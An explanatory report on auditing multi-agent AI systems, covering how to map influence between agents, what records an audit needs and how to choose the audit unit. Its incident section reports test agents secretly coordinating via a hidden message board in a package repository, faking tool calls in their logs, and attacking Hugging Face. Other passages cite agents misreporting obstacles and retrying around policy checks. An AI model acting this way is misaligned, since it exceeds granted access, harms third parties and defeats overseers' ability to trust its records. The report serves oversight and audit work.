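# Auditing multi-agent AI systems: choosing what to audit as one unit, and keeping up with changing interactions

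## Agents, links and audits

A multi-agent AI system is a group of AI agents in which one agent's work can change another's. Most of these agents run on large language models, the kind of model behind chatbots. Companies use them to write software, answer customers and process documents. To process a form, for example, one agent may read it, a second decide what to do with it, and a third carry out the decision. Auditing such a system means examining it against stated criteria and reaching a conclusion that someone outside the team can check.

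An auditor who examines one agent at least knows what they are auditing. When agents call one another, share files and hand on work, the object of the audit is harder to define and may soon change.

### The basic terms

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written at the Gradient Institute for the Australian government, defines an agent as a language model that works in a loop, planning how to make progress on a task, acting through its tools, observing the result and starting again. Ordinary software surrounds the model. The harness runs the loop and turns the model's output into actions, and the scaffold supplies tools, memory and access to services. A script that sends each incoming letter to a language model once and files the answer is not an agent under this definition, because it has no loop. The same group's earlier paper, *Risk Analysis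 Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), counted any AI system that observes an environment and acts on it, and its first examples were game-playing programs. The narrower definition is the useful one here.

An organisation can run many copies of an agent from one specification. Each running copy is an instance and has its own context, which is the text the model uses to choose its next step. Two instances of the same coding agent can therefore have different information and act differently.

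A link is any channel through which one agent affects another. It can be a call (a direct request from one agent to another), a message, or a folder that both agents can read and write. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), a government summary of the Gradient Institute's work, describes a public experiment in which several agents shared a file system. One agent made up a contact list and asked another to use it. The second created an empty file whose name implied that it should hold 93 contacts. The error spread through this file, which all the other agents took as evidence that a real list had once existed and had recently become corrupted. They turned their whole effort to recovering the list, even though people repeatedly told them that it had never existed.

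A handoff occurs when one agent passes a task or a result to another. Every handoff needs a link, but many links don't involve one. For example, two assistants that read the same calendar influence each other even though neither gives the other anything to do.

In these terms, a multi-agent system is two or more agents that can affect what the others do or know. This definition is deliberately broad. It includes two AI office assistants that belong to different employees and edit the same spreadsheet, even if nobody thinks of them as a system.

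A trace is the ordered record of what the agents did on one task. Reid and colleagues include the inputs an agent received, its intermediate reasoning, its tool calls and their results. When a task involves several agents, someone has to join their separate traces with the messages that passed between them, and records tend to fail at this step. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent A that delegates a task to an agent B, which uses a third-party add-on to call an outside service and gets sensitive data back. The log shows B's request to the service, but it doesn't show that A started the task or that B chose the add-on at runtime, so an auditor reading it could tell which agent acted last but not why.

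### What an audit is, and what it is not

Suppose a company has a rule that a person must approve every payment above $10,000, and an agent makes the payments.

An evaluation tests how an agent behaves. The team gives the agent a few hundred made-up cases, some of them above the limit, and counts how often it stops to ask for approval. Monitoring tracks the running system. A dashboard shows payments as they go out, and an alarm sounds when a large one has no approval attached. In an audit, the auditor uses records to determine whether the rule held for a chosen set of agents over a fixed period, using a method that a second examiner could repeat. Test results and monitoring logs may both serve as evidence, but neither is enough alone. A good test score does not show what the agent did last March, and an alarm that stayed silent may have had the wrong setting.

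Nian and colleagues are stricter than most about what the conclusion has to contain. They write an audit verdict as

$$V = (s, c, \nu, r, \sigma)$$

where $s$ is the action under audit, $c$ the circumstances in which it took place, $\nu$ the finding (the action complied with a stated policy or violated it), $r$ the component or chain of components responsible, and $\sigma$ the protection of the record against later changes. Drop any one of the five and the verdict is incomplete or not worth trusting.

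An audit needs the second item, $c$, because a log of actions alone can omit how the agent arrived at them. In the paper's example, an agent queries customer records and then sends an email, and the log records both actions. The log omits that the agent first tried to send a different email, that a policy check blocked it, and that the agent changed the text, tried again and got a person's approval. From the log alone, an auditor cannot distinguish a run that was never blocked from one in which the agent got around the policy by retrying.

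The finding $\nu$ also hides a third possibility, which is that the record may not allow any answer. Write $F_\pi$ for the set of fields that an auditor needs in order to decide a policy $\pi$. If even one field in $F_\pi$ is absent from every recorded step that could have supplied it, the policy is undecidable from that record, however many events the log holds. Nian and colleagues say that this is not a deep result, but it matters in practice. In the payments example, a log without an approval field can never show that the rule held, however much else it records.

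They rank protection, $\sigma$, in four levels. At the lowest, anyone with access can alter an entry unnoticed. At the second, a system can only add to the log. At the third, each entry carries a cryptographic fingerprint that ties it to the previous one, so changing an entry breaks the chain after it. At the highest, digital signatures let an outsider verify the record without relying on the system that produced it, which is the strongest form of "evidence that others can check". This protection need not slow agents down much. In tests of Aegis, a tool from the same research group that inspects tool calls before they run and signs the records, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds over 1,000 calls. But Aegis records which agent made a call better than it records the chain of requests behind the call, which is a real gap for a group of agents.

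The scheme covers only rules that a machine can check, such as "this tool needs prior approval", not rules that need judgement, such as a ban on disclosing anything that could identify a customer. Nian and colleagues have not yet completed an audit from start to finish on a single deployed system, so their five items are best read as a specification of a good conclusion. The items are written for audits after the fact, but an organisation may well want an audit before launch, based on evidence from trial runs.

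Terminology in this field is not settled. In their 2026 glossary, Reid and colleagues count continuous monitoring as part of evaluation, and list audit with evaluation, red-teaming (deliberate attacks that look for faults) and conformance testing as "assurance activities". Risk managers use "evaluation" to mean deciding whether a risk is acceptable or needs treatment. Anyone who commissions an audit should find out what the supplier means by these terms.

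Companies mostly rely on people to evaluate their agents. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams and surveyed practitioners between April and November 2025. Of the 31 survey respondents with deployed systems who answered the question on methods, 74% relied on people to check outputs and 52% used a language model as a judge, with many combining the two. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no benchmark (a set of tasks with known right answers). An auditor of a typical deployment will probably find expert sign-offs and user feedback, but no test set to rerun.

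### The two questions

Any audit of a multi-agent system has to answer two questions that an audit of a single agent mostly gets to skip.

An auditor has to choose the audit unit, which is the part of a deployment that the audit examines as a whole and reaches a conclusion about. It could be an agent, a pair of agents, a workflow, or everything the organisation runs. The Australian department says the subject of analysis must be the whole multi-agent system, because individually safe agents can still make up an unsafe system. That is feasible for a company with a handful of agents. If a company's staff run thousands of assistants over the same shared drive, it is not clear that anyone could draw a boundary around the whole system.

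An audit must also establish how long its conclusion holds. A conclusion about what a group of agents did in the past doesn't go out of date, but the people who pay for audits usually want to know whether they can keep the deployment running. Answering that assumes that future interactions will look like the ones the auditor saw, and they may not. Even a routine model update can change them. Pan and colleagues found that newer models can break working agent setups, to the point where teams keep old models in service beside the new ones. An audit conclusion therefore needs re-audit triggers, which are changes, named in advance, after which the conclusion no longer stands without a new check.

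### How common multi-agent systems are

Reid and colleagues' consultations with industry give the most direct account of practice in mid-2026. They spoke to people from online marketplaces, insurers, financial services firms and start-ups that supply agents. The group was small (the acknowledgements thank ten people by name), so the findings are informed impressions rather than a full survey of the industry.

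Organisations had several agents but rarely connected them deliberately, and Reid and colleagues had yet to see a company do so across business functions through explicit protocols. The main exception was software development, where commercial coding tools start worker agents that handle parts of a task in parallel, directed by a lead agent. Assistants working for different employees also interacted by accident through shared documents, calendars and codebases.

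Customer-facing systems sometimes had several stages, such as a router agent that passed a query to a specialist. These looked more like a relay than a team. Often only one agent was active at a time, and the specialist received the entire original context along with the task, which left little room for misunderstanding. Such relays meet the definition above, though whether to count them as multi-agent systems is partly a matter of taste.

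Newer figures suggest an increase, but it is unclear how many organisations have deployed multi-agent systems and how many are still developing them. KPMG, which sells advice on the subject, published its *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey* for the third quarter of 2026 in September. It puts 25% of US organisations under the heading of multi-agent systems, up from 6% in each of the previous two quarters. KPMG describes the 25% in one passage as "actively developing or implementing" such systems, in another as organisations that "have deployed" them, and in the list of key findings as "developing or deploying" them.

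The June edition's figure of 18% should not be plotted in the same series as September's 25%. KPMG's *AI Investment and Agent Deployment Hold Steady Amid Growing Focus on Pragmatism* (2026) reports that 18% of organisations were "orchestrating" multiple agents across workflows, up from 9% a quarter before. The respondents were 204 leaders of US organisations with annual revenue of at least $1 billion. Orchestrating appears to be a separate answer in the questionnaire, since TechInformed's account of an earlier KPMG survey gives separate figures of 17% for developing or implementing multi-agent systems and 9% for orchestration across workflows.

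Analysts at the research firm Forrester are cooler. In Forrester's *The State Of Agentic AI In 2026*, three-quarters of enterprise leaders report that they are adopting agentic AI, but only a small minority have it in meaningful production, and scaled multi-agent systems are "rarer still". Forrester attaches no number to that last remark. Nor did Pan and colleagues measure a multi-agent share, though their data suggest that in 2025 it was low: about 8% of the surveyed systems mainly served other software instead of people, and 16 of the 20 interviewed teams used workflows whose steps the developers had fixed in advance. (59% of systems used more than one model, but a single agent can use several models, so that figure is no substitute.)

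If KPMG's September respondents resemble its June ones, perhaps a quarter of very large US companies are at least working on multi-agent systems, and some smaller, unknown share run them at scale. All these surveys cover only deliberately built systems and leave out accidental ones, such as assistants that happen to interact through a shared document, which may be much more common.

### An invented insurer

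The worked examples in the following sections use one invented deployment with invented numbers, but broadly similar systems exist. One team that Pan and colleagues interviewed runs agents that help clinicians prepare insurance approval requests and obtain approval. The agents work in a fixed order: they look up the coverage, review whether the treatment is medically necessary, and identify risks.

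The invented insurer handles 1,000 claims a week with eight agents that it owns and runs itself. They are Intake, Reader, Triage, Assessor, Fraud, Payments, Messages and Thresholds. The agents call one another 5,200 times a week, an average of 5.2 calls per claim.

| Calling agent | Agent that receives the call | Calls per week |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | Reader | 1,000 |
| Intake | Triage | 1,000 |
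| Triage | Assessor | 900 |
| Assessor | Fraud | 600 |
| Fraud | Assessor | 200 |
| Assessor | Triage | 100 |
| Assessor | Payments | 700 |
| Payments | Messages | 700 |
| Total | | 5,200 |

The same numbers, agent by agent:

| Agent | Calls made per week | Calls received per week |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | 2,000 | 0 |
| Reader | 0 | 1,000 |
| Triage | 900 | 1,100 |
| Assessor | 1,400 | 1,100 |
| Fraud | 200 | 600 |
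| Payments | 700 | 700 |
| Messages | 0 | 700 |
| Thresholds | 0 | 0 |

Thresholds neither makes nor receives calls. It reads the claims store, a database that Assessor writes to, and writes a note that Triage reads. Reader and Fraud run on the same base language model.

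## Mapping which agents affect one another

The invented insurer's call table lists eight caller-receiver pairs, none of which includes Thresholds. A map drawn from that table alone would leave Thresholds unconnected, even though its note can change how Triage sorts every claim. An audit map therefore has to show influence as well as calls.

### Call graph and influence graph

A call graph has an arrow from each agent to every agent it calls. The invented insurer's call graph looks like this:

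```
               Thresholds

Intake --------> Triage <---> Assessor <---> Fraud
  |                              |
  v                              v
Reader                        Payments ----> Messages
```

An influence graph has an arrow wherever one agent's output can change another's behaviour. Every call gives at least one arrow, from caller to receiver, because the receiver acts on the request. Most calls also give an arrow from receiver to caller, which is missing only if the caller ignores the answer. For example, when Intake calls Reader, Reader sends back the details it found on the claim form. If Reader gets the date of an accident wrong, Intake passes the wrong date to Triage.

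Assume that the insurer's agents all use the answers they get. The influence graph is then:

```
               Thresholds <------+
                   |             |
                   v             |
Intake <-------> Triage <---> Assessor <---> Fraud
  ^                              ^
  |                              |
  v                              v
Reader                        Payments <---> Messages
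```

The call graph has 8 arrows and the influence graph has 14. These are the six extra ones:

| Extra arrow | What carries the influence | Where an auditor would look |
|---|---|---|
| Reader to Intake | Details from the claim form | Answers in Intake's trace |
| Triage to Intake | The route chosen for the claim | Answers in Intake's trace |
| Payments to Assessor | Confirmation or refusal of a payment | Answers in Assessor's trace |
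| Messages to Payments | Delivery receipt | Answers in Payments' trace |
| Assessor to Thresholds | Decisions in the claims store | The store's read and write logs |
| Thresholds to Triage | The note | The note's history and Triage's context |

The two arrows at Thresholds complete a loop. Assessor's decisions shape the note, and the note shapes what Triage sends to Assessor for later decisions. If Assessor becomes slightly too strict, this loop could reinforce the error week after week, and nothing in the call graph would show the route.

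Call counts are also a poor guide to an agent's influence. Triage receives 1,100 calls a week, and a single note could affect how it handles all of them. Thresholds has zero weight on a map weighted by calls. The choice of graph also affects which agents to audit as one unit. Every agent can reach every other by following the influence arrows, but only Triage, Assessor and Fraud can all reach one another by following the calls.

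### Building the map

An auditor can build the map in five steps.

1. List the agent specifications and the running instances. A specification covers the model, the instructions, the tools and the permissions. For each one, the auditor needs to know how many copies run, when they start and stop, and what they keep between tasks. The list should come from the system that starts the agents, since a design document won't include the test copy that an engineer forgot to switch off. Several instances can share one point on the map if they cannot affect each other. If two copies of Assessor can read each other's decisions in the claims store, they need separate points, or at least an arrow from Assessor to itself.

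2. Collect the calls from traces over a stated time window, and add a return arrow wherever the caller uses the answer. A shared task number, such as the claim number, lets the auditor join the traces of different agents. It also helps to count each call at both ends. In the invented insurer's figures, the agents made 5,200 calls and received 5,200. If Reader had received 1,050 calls while Intake had made only 1,000, either some of Intake's trace would be missing or something else would be calling Reader.

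3. Add links through shared files, memory and tools. For each of these, the auditor asks who can write to it, who can read from it, and whether anything that one agent leaves behind stays where another can find it. File names, cached pages and error messages all count. It is easiest to draw the shared store as its own point. If 1,200 agents can all read and write to one store, direct arrows between them would number up to 1,200 × 1,199 = 1,438,800, while arrows to and from the store number at most 2,400. Each route through a store should have a label, "possible" if the permissions allow it and "observed" if the logs show one agent reading what another wrote. Finding out whether the reading changed anything takes an experiment.

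4. Record shared models separately. Reader and Fraud run on the same base model, but nothing that Reader writes reaches Fraud through that model. What they share is a possible cause of error. If the model misreads a certain kind of invoice, Reader may extract the wrong amount and Fraud may look at the same invoice and find nothing odd. An arrow between them would suggest the wrong remedy, because cutting off communication would leave both errors in place. A list of models, versions and the agents that use them is enough. (Reader can also affect Fraud in the ordinary way, through Intake, Triage and Assessor, so when both get a claim wrong the auditor has two explanations to separate.)

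5. Compare the map with the declared design. An arrow that appears on the map but not in the design is an undeclared link, and someone has to approve it or remove it. An arrow that appears only in the design is harder to interpret. The agents may have stopped using the route, they may use it only when something fails, or the records may be incomplete. Suppose that the invented insurer's design document shows claims moving in one direction, from Intake to Messages. The traces would contradict it, since Assessor sends 100 claims a week back to Triage.

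The finished map needs a date and a time window, because the arrows will change.

### What the records must contain

Each of the five items in Nian and colleagues' verdict formula, $V = (s, c, \nu, r, \sigma)$, depends on a condition that the records must meet. These conditions also work as a checklist for mapping, and most come with measures that an auditor can calculate.

The first condition, action recoverability, supplies $s$, the action under audit. It covers tool calls, file operations, database queries, approvals and delegations. Let $S_{\text{rel}}$ be the set of such actions that took place and $S_{\text{cov}}$ the set of those with any entry in the record. For an action $s$, let $F(s)$ be the fields needed to reconstruct it and $\hat F(s)$ the fields that survive. The two measures are

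$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|S_{\text{cov}}|}{|S_{\text{rel}}|}, \qquad \text{fidelity} = \frac{1}{|S_{\text{cov}}|} \sum_{s \in S_{\text{cov}}} \frac{|F(s) \cap \hat F(s)|}{|F(s)|}.$$

Suppose the invented insurer logs the caller, receiver and time of all 5,200 weekly calls, but not the request or the answer. Coverage of calls is 100%, but fidelity is 60%, because the logs record three of the five fields. That is enough to draw the call graph but not to check any return arrow. Suppose the agents also carry out 1,000 file and database operations a week, and nobody logs them. Coverage falls to 5,200/6,200, or about 84%, and the missing 16% contains everything Thresholds does. Overall coverage can therefore be high even when a whole agent is missing from the map.

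Lifecycle coverage supplies $c$, the circumstances. Nian and colleagues divide a run into phases, such as a retry or a wait for approval, and measure both the share of phases on record and the amount of activity in the missing ones. They need both measurements because a record with 90% of the phases could lack one step or a thousand. A map can miss a route that agents use only in unusual phases. For example, if a logging tool keeps only the final, successful path of each claim, the map loses the arrow from Assessor back to Triage. The measure also cannot distinguish a phase that never happened from one that nobody recorded. Nian and colleagues suggest explicit markers at the start and end of each phase, but call telling the two apart an open problem. Until someone solves it, a missing arrow is weak evidence that no link exists.

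Policy checkability supplies the finding, $\nu$. An auditor can write the declared design as rules that a machine can check, such as "only Assessor may call Payments", and then count how many of them the records can settle. If the records can settle seven out of ten, the other three have no finding, and the auditor should not report them as passes. Nian and colleagues also measure the delay between a violation and when the record can reveal it. If an insurer joins its traces every Sunday, it may not be able to establish that an agent made a forbidden call on Monday until the following Sunday.

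Responsibility attribution supplies $r$. For a payment at the invented insurer, the chain of agents runs back from Payments to Assessor, Triage and Intake. If each log entry names only the immediate caller and carries no claim number, an auditor can recover two of the four agents. Nian and colleagues count the share of actions with a complete chain and the average length recovered. They add that when several components jointly produce an outcome, the chain becomes part of a graph, with an arrow from one component to another if the first one's output influenced the second one's action. This graph shows only influence that occurred, whereas an audit map also includes influence that could occur. Building the graph requires records of what each component read as well as what it wrote. Ordinary traces list what each step did but not what it relied on, so the auditor has to infer the dependencies.

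Evidence integrity supplies $\sigma$, the protection of the record. Someone has to spend time verifying the signatures, and a signature added later cannot show whether the record was changed before signing. Only two of the existing approaches that Nian and colleagues surveyed offered any protection that would reveal tampering. Evidence integrity matters more when the agents belong to different organisations, since no single organisation controls the whole record.

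To show how far current software falls short, Nian and colleagues scanned six open-source agent projects: OpenHands, Generative Agents, SWE-agent, Gorilla, MLAgentBench and CodeAct. Their tool, Agent Audit, searches code for security weaknesses without running it. It produced 617 findings, of which 269 (44%) were critical. Of all findings, 64% concerned tool functions that accept unchecked input from the language model. They argue that security comes before auditability, because a record of who did what is of little use if an attacker can control the tools or if agents never prove their identity to each other.

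That argument is reasonable, but the scan doesn't measure auditability, because it did not test whether any of the six projects logs its handoffs or whether an outsider could rebuild a run from the logs. Nian and colleagues accept this and call the results proxy evidence, though they go further in a heading, where they call the public default "audit-blind". The counts also need caution, because only 134 of the 617 findings fall in the tool's highest confidence tier. In a separate scan of OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, a later version of the tool produced 680 raw findings and then classed 615 of them (90%) as likely false positives. Most of those reflected OpenClaw's deliberate trust in its plugins, so the rate does not carry over to the six projects, but it shows that a raw count can be far higher than the number of real faults. The 617 findings are a good reason to check the security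 of the logging before relying on a map, but they provide almost no evidence of how complete the map will be.

### Tracing causes and effects with Agent-BOM

Once the links are on record, an auditor can follow them from a bad outcome to its cause. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents*, propose a format for this called Agent-BOM. The name comes from the software bill of materials, a list of the components in a program. Agent-BOM adds what happened while the agents ran, and has the form

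$$B = (A, V, E, \alpha)$$

where $A$ is the set of agents, $V$ the points, $E$ the arrows and $\alpha$ a set of security labels, such as the source of an item or whether a user confirmed an action.

The points are finer-grained than whole agents and form two layers. One layer holds things that last, such as models, instructions, tools and long-term memory. The other holds the steps of a particular run: an input arrives, and the agent forms a goal, gathers context, reasons, decides, acts and observes the result. Four kinds of arrow show what an agent consists of, which step leads to the next, which tool or memory a step used, and how agents connect through messages, delegation, replies or shared memory. The arrow from an agent to its model is of the first kind. The invented insurer's Reader and Fraud agents would each have an arrow to the same model point but no direct arrow between them,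 in line with step 4.

An audit rule in Agent-BOM has four parts:

$$R = \langle v_{\text{entry}},\ P_{\text{back}},\ P_{\text{fwd}},\ C \rangle$$

The auditor starts at a suspicious point or arrow, $v_{\text{entry}}$, then traces backward along $P_{\text{back}}$ to find the problem's source and forward along $P_{\text{fwd}}$ to find what it affected. The auditor then checks whether the path meets the conditions $C$ for a violation. Li and colleagues tested this on a planner with two executor agents, after tampering with the goal that one executor received. The audit started at the altered message. Tracing backward showed that the planner had assigned different roles from those in the message, and tracing forward showed that the executor had accepted the new goal and passed it to the other executor.

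For an overpaid claim at the invented insurer, the entry point would be the payment. The backward path might run through Assessor's approval, Triage's choice of route, and the Thresholds note to older decisions in the claims store. The forward path would include the letter that Messages sent and the claims store, where Thresholds may soon read the new decision and carry the error into its next note.

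An auditor tracing how information spreads in Agent-BOM has to reverse the arrows for memory reads, for the same reason that a call graph needs return arrows. A read arrow runs from the reader to the memory because the reader starts the action, but the information moves the other way. If one agent writes a false fact to memory and another reads it, both arrows point at the memory, so a forward trace stops there without reaching the second agent.

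Li and colleagues build the graph in four stages. They extract the lasting components from code and configuration, turn runtime logs into steps, add recording inside the software where the logs lack detail, and combine the results into a graph. The third stage will be difficult for an ordinary deployment, because standard logs rarely show how an agent's context was assembled. Li and colleagues warn that coarse logs produce incomplete graphs, and name long-term memory and multi-agent collaboration among the hardest cases.

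Li and colleagues draw their evidence from four attacks staged on OpenClaw. Together, the attacks covered all ten categories on a widely used list of agent risks. This evidence shows that the format can express these attacks, but it doesn't include a rate of missed links or false alarms. They also assume throughout that the recording system is honest and hasn't been tampered with.

### A map that missed a channel

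In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in the tests, which measured skill at cyberattacks. OpenAI says it intends to keep agents isolated from one another in most training and evaluation settings, and lets them delegate to each other in a fraction of samples. In those samples, the agents have an official collaboration tool, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. A map of these tests based on the declared design would therefore show many agents with no connections between them.

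The actual map of interactions was very different. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents were on an unsanctioned message board. Between July 8 and July 13 they exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI. Two were from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one was from Redwood Research, a safety research group.

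The board was inside a package repository, a service the agents downloaded software from. Agents left messages there as folder names, and METR found that this required only the minimal permissions for installing packages. A call graph would have shown many agents calling the repository and no agent calling another.

The questions in step 3 would have raised this possibility early. The agents could write to the service and read from it, so they could find what other agents left there. OpenAI reports that agents had built an earlier board in the same service in May, using shared credentials that OpenAI had given them for downloading packages. In the first message, an agent asked whether any other agent had a missing file. This is easier to see in hindsight, and a careful map would also have shown many possible links that no agent ever used, but it would have shown that the agents were not isolated.

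The incident also shows why the first step is to list instances rather than models. About 95% of the agents in the attack were instances of one internal research model, and the rest were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol. A map with one point per model would have had only two points, and nearly all of the communication would have been hidden inside one of them.

METR reconstructed the links by matching messages on the board with the agents that wrote and read them. It worked from about 1.2 million entries, which reduced to roughly 63,000 messages and 6,000 files, and from about 1,300 agent transcripts. OpenAI selected the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. It later searched for the board's address and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which were in the first set. The second search was much better at finding agents that used the board, but it could not find agents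 that communicated only elsewhere.

METR also tested how complete its records were by taking 100 random messages from the board and looking in the records for the action that produced each one. It concluded that the agents in its transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity, but gaps within the transcripts reduced the share it could see to a bit over 90%. Any auditor can run the same check on a communication channel. Even if the auditor finds the sender of all 100 sampled messages, up to about 3% of the channel's messages could still have no sender in the traces, at 95% confidence.

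A sample from one channel does not cover the others, and these agents used more than one. They had started a different board about five hours before the main one, and some shared files through outside services. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned communication within the package repository. METR thought this plausible but did not investigate it closely, and its own scans suggested that agents sent only a small minority of messages outside the repository.

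The traces were not fully reliable either. METR estimates that over 7% of the transcripts contained tool calls that an agent had deliberately faked, so the record showed one command while another ran. All the cases it found were small experiments and easy to spot. But OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see, which is hard to reconcile with METR's count. It is safer to assume that an agent's trace can be wrong about its links, and that the auditor needs a second record from a system the agent can't write to, such as the shared service's access log.

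The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, so METR estimated them and checked its method against 20 exact times from OpenAI. Without times, an auditor can tell that two agents used the same store but not which one could have influenced the other.

Finding a link between agents is also of little use if only one team knows about it. Around May 26, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board. On June 27, responders to a security alert traced it to a test whose agents were using the repository as a message board, and the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. When the repository failed in early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know that the board existed or why it mattered. The cyber tests resumed on July 7, and by the next day the agents had a new board.

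## Choosing between single agents, handoffs, workflows, groups and the whole system

A map of the links shows what an auditor could examine together, but not how much to include in one audit. The invented insurer's eight agents can form 2⁸ − 1 = 255 sets, from one agent to all eight, which is too many to audit. In practice the auditor chooses among a few kinds of unit, each of which reveals some faults and hides others.

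### Seven candidate units

One agent is the smallest unit and the easiest to test well, because the auditor picks the inputs, knows the right answers in advance and can repeat the test. An auditor could test the insurer's Reader, for example, on claim forms whose dates and amounts a person has already checked. Such a test reveals misread fields, broken tools and ignored instructions, but misses any fault that depends on what another agent sends to the Reader or does with its answer.

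An audit of a handoff covers two agents and whatever passes between them. Some faults only show up when an auditor compares what one agent was supposed to pass on with what the other received. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues studied more than 2,500 recorded runs of agents that worked for different people or organisations, using models as recent as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. When one agent delegated a task, the conditions attached to it, such as a price ceiling or a required approval, often disappeared or became narrower or broader. The receiving agent can then follow its instructions and still do something that nobody authorised. An audit of the handoff catches this, but it misses effects that build up over many steps.

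A path follows one task through the workflow from start to finish. For a paid claim at the insurer, the main path runs from Intake through Triage, Assessor and Payments to Messages. The best reason to audit a path is that harm usually reaches a person at its end, where the auditor can compare the outcome with the facts. Path audits reveal small losses that add up and weak points that are dangerous only in sequence. They miss the ways one task influences another, such as through the Thresholds note.

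A group is a set of agents that keep influencing one another across many tasks. Triage, Assessor and Thresholds form one at the insurer. Auditing a group as one unit is useful for finding feedback loops and false agreement, which don't show up in a single claim, but it misses whatever enters from outside the group. One way to choose a group is to take agents that can all reach one another by calls.

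An auditor who treats the whole deployment as the unit doesn't have to guess in advance which interactions matter. An auditor of OpenAI's cyber tests who had picked one agent, or one official delegation, would have missed the message board. But the auditor may learn little from a result for the whole deployment about where a fault lies.

An organisation-level audit adds everything else the company runs, including staff assistants, and mostly examines how the company approves and tracks its agents. It can find links that no team owns, but it rarely tests behaviour closely enough to find a fault in one agent.

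The largest unit is a population of agents with many owners, such as all the trading agents in an electricity market. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, describe how such agents could move as a herd and make prices unstable. They argue that good behaviour by each component does not guarantee good behaviour overall, so someone has to assess these effects across the whole market. Their argument is based on scenarios, and they did not measure how often such effects occur. A population audit would also reveal little about any one company's agents.

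| Unit | Example at the invented insurer | Access the auditor needs | What drives the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Reader | The specification and a way to run the agent alone | Test cases with known answers |
| Handoff | Assessor to Payments | Both agents' records, including the receiver's context | Matching requests with what the receiver did |
| Path | One paid claim, from Intake to Messages | All traces for the task, joined by claim number | The length of the records |
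| Group | Triage, Assessor and Thresholds | Traces, plus read and write logs for the claims store and the note | Waiting for effects to travel round the loop |
| Whole deployment | All eight agents with their stores and tools | All of the above, for every agent | Volume, and runs that are hard to repeat |
| Organisation | Every agent the insurer runs, including staff assistants | Inventories, policies and several departments' records | Getting departments to cooperate |
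| Population | The claims agents of many insurers | Data from many owners | No single owner can demand the others' data |

### The case for the whole system

The main argument for auditing everything together is that failures do not decompose: a group of agents can fail even when each agent in it passes its own audit. Reid and colleagues made this the premise of their 2025 report and listed six ways in which it can happen. Three of them matter most for the choice of unit. Errors cascade when one agent's mistake becomes another's input and later agents reinforce it. Agents miscommunicate when they misread a message, lose information or get stuck in a conversational loop. And they reach a false consensus when they repeat each other's errors instead of judging independently. (The other three are shared weaknesses in agents built on similar models, wrong assumptions about what other agents know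 or want, and conflicting goals.)

All three failures require an interaction between agents, so tests of a single agent can't reveal them. In their 2026 report, Reid and colleagues extend this argument to agents with different owners, whose interactions can fail in ways that no single organisation's controls cover.

Shekkizhar and colleagues recorded cascading errors in their runs. One agent, whose browser tool was switched off, reported that it had no web access, though it could have fetched pages with a short script. Other agents accept a false report like this, and none of them tries again. Agents sometimes repeated a calculation, but no agent in any run checked another's factual claim against a source.

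*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes false consensus in case studies where agents had to settle on a probability. In one case, the agents criticised each other's views until a correct minority opinion disappeared. In another, a chain of agents ended with a confident estimate because the later agents never checked whether the earlier evidence had any substance. These are single cases, so they show that the failures happen but not how often.

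The best-known count of failures comes from Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* They collected runs from seven open-source multi-agent frameworks and had six experts annotate them. They counted a run as a failure if the agents did not achieve their task. Six of the systems failed on between 41% and 87% of tasks, but they were tested on different benchmarks, so the rates can't be used to rank them.

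The annotators sorted the failures into 14 types. At first, three annotators working separately barely agreed, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.24 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). They rewrote the definitions over several rounds and reached 0.88. A language model applying the final definitions agreed with the experts with a kappa of 0.77. In the April 2025 version, 42% of failures concerned specification, 37% misalignment between agents and 21% verification of the result. The collection has since grown to 1,642 traces labelled by a language model, according to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), a paper on human judgement in AI systems.

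The failures are labeled by kind, not by the smallest set of agents whose records would have revealed them, so the 37% can't be read as the share that only a multi-agent audit could find. For example, the "misalignment between agents" category includes cases in which an agent's action contradicts its own reasoning, which an auditor could spot in that agent's trace alone. Similarly, a bad specification may affect one agent or all of them.

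The failure rates are also out of date, because these systems ran on GPT-4o and Claude 3 models. Cemri and colleagues conjecture that better models won't be enough, since many failures come from how the agents are organised. Clarifying roles and changing the architecture brought modest gains, such as 15.6% for ChatDev, a simulated software company. The newer runs give their conjecture some support, at least on verification, because much stronger models still accepted each other's claims without checking them.

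The evidence supports auditing a unit larger than one agent, but that unit doesn't have to be the whole system. If Assessor approves $900 and Payments reads it as $9,000, those two agents' records are enough to find the error. An auditor needs to examine the whole deployment only when every agent contributes to the behavior being audited, or when the auditor can't tell which ones do. Some properties can be checked one agent at a time. If the insurer caps each agent's computing bill at $1,000 a week, the eight agents together can't spend more than $8,000, so confirming that limit doesn't require a system-wide audit.

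### The case for smaller units

Auditing a large unit can hide individual faults, particularly when the auditor reduces it to one score. Shekkizhar and colleagues scored each run in three layers: what happened in each agent's environment, whether the final result was correct, and how each agent behaved in its messages. An agent could deliver a correct result but leak confidential data along the way. In an antitrust case, one agent listed an expert's report as "not provided" although it had never contacted the agent that held the file. Faults like these don't show up in the overall score, which gives credit to whichever agent completes the task. Shekkizhar and colleagues therefore want each agent judged separately, by how well it serves the interests of the person or organisation it works for.

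Yet they needed records from both sides to make that judgement. An outsider who reads only the final document can't tell whether "not provided" is a mistake or a lie. Their finding therefore supports measuring each agent separately, within a unit large enough to show what information the other agents had.

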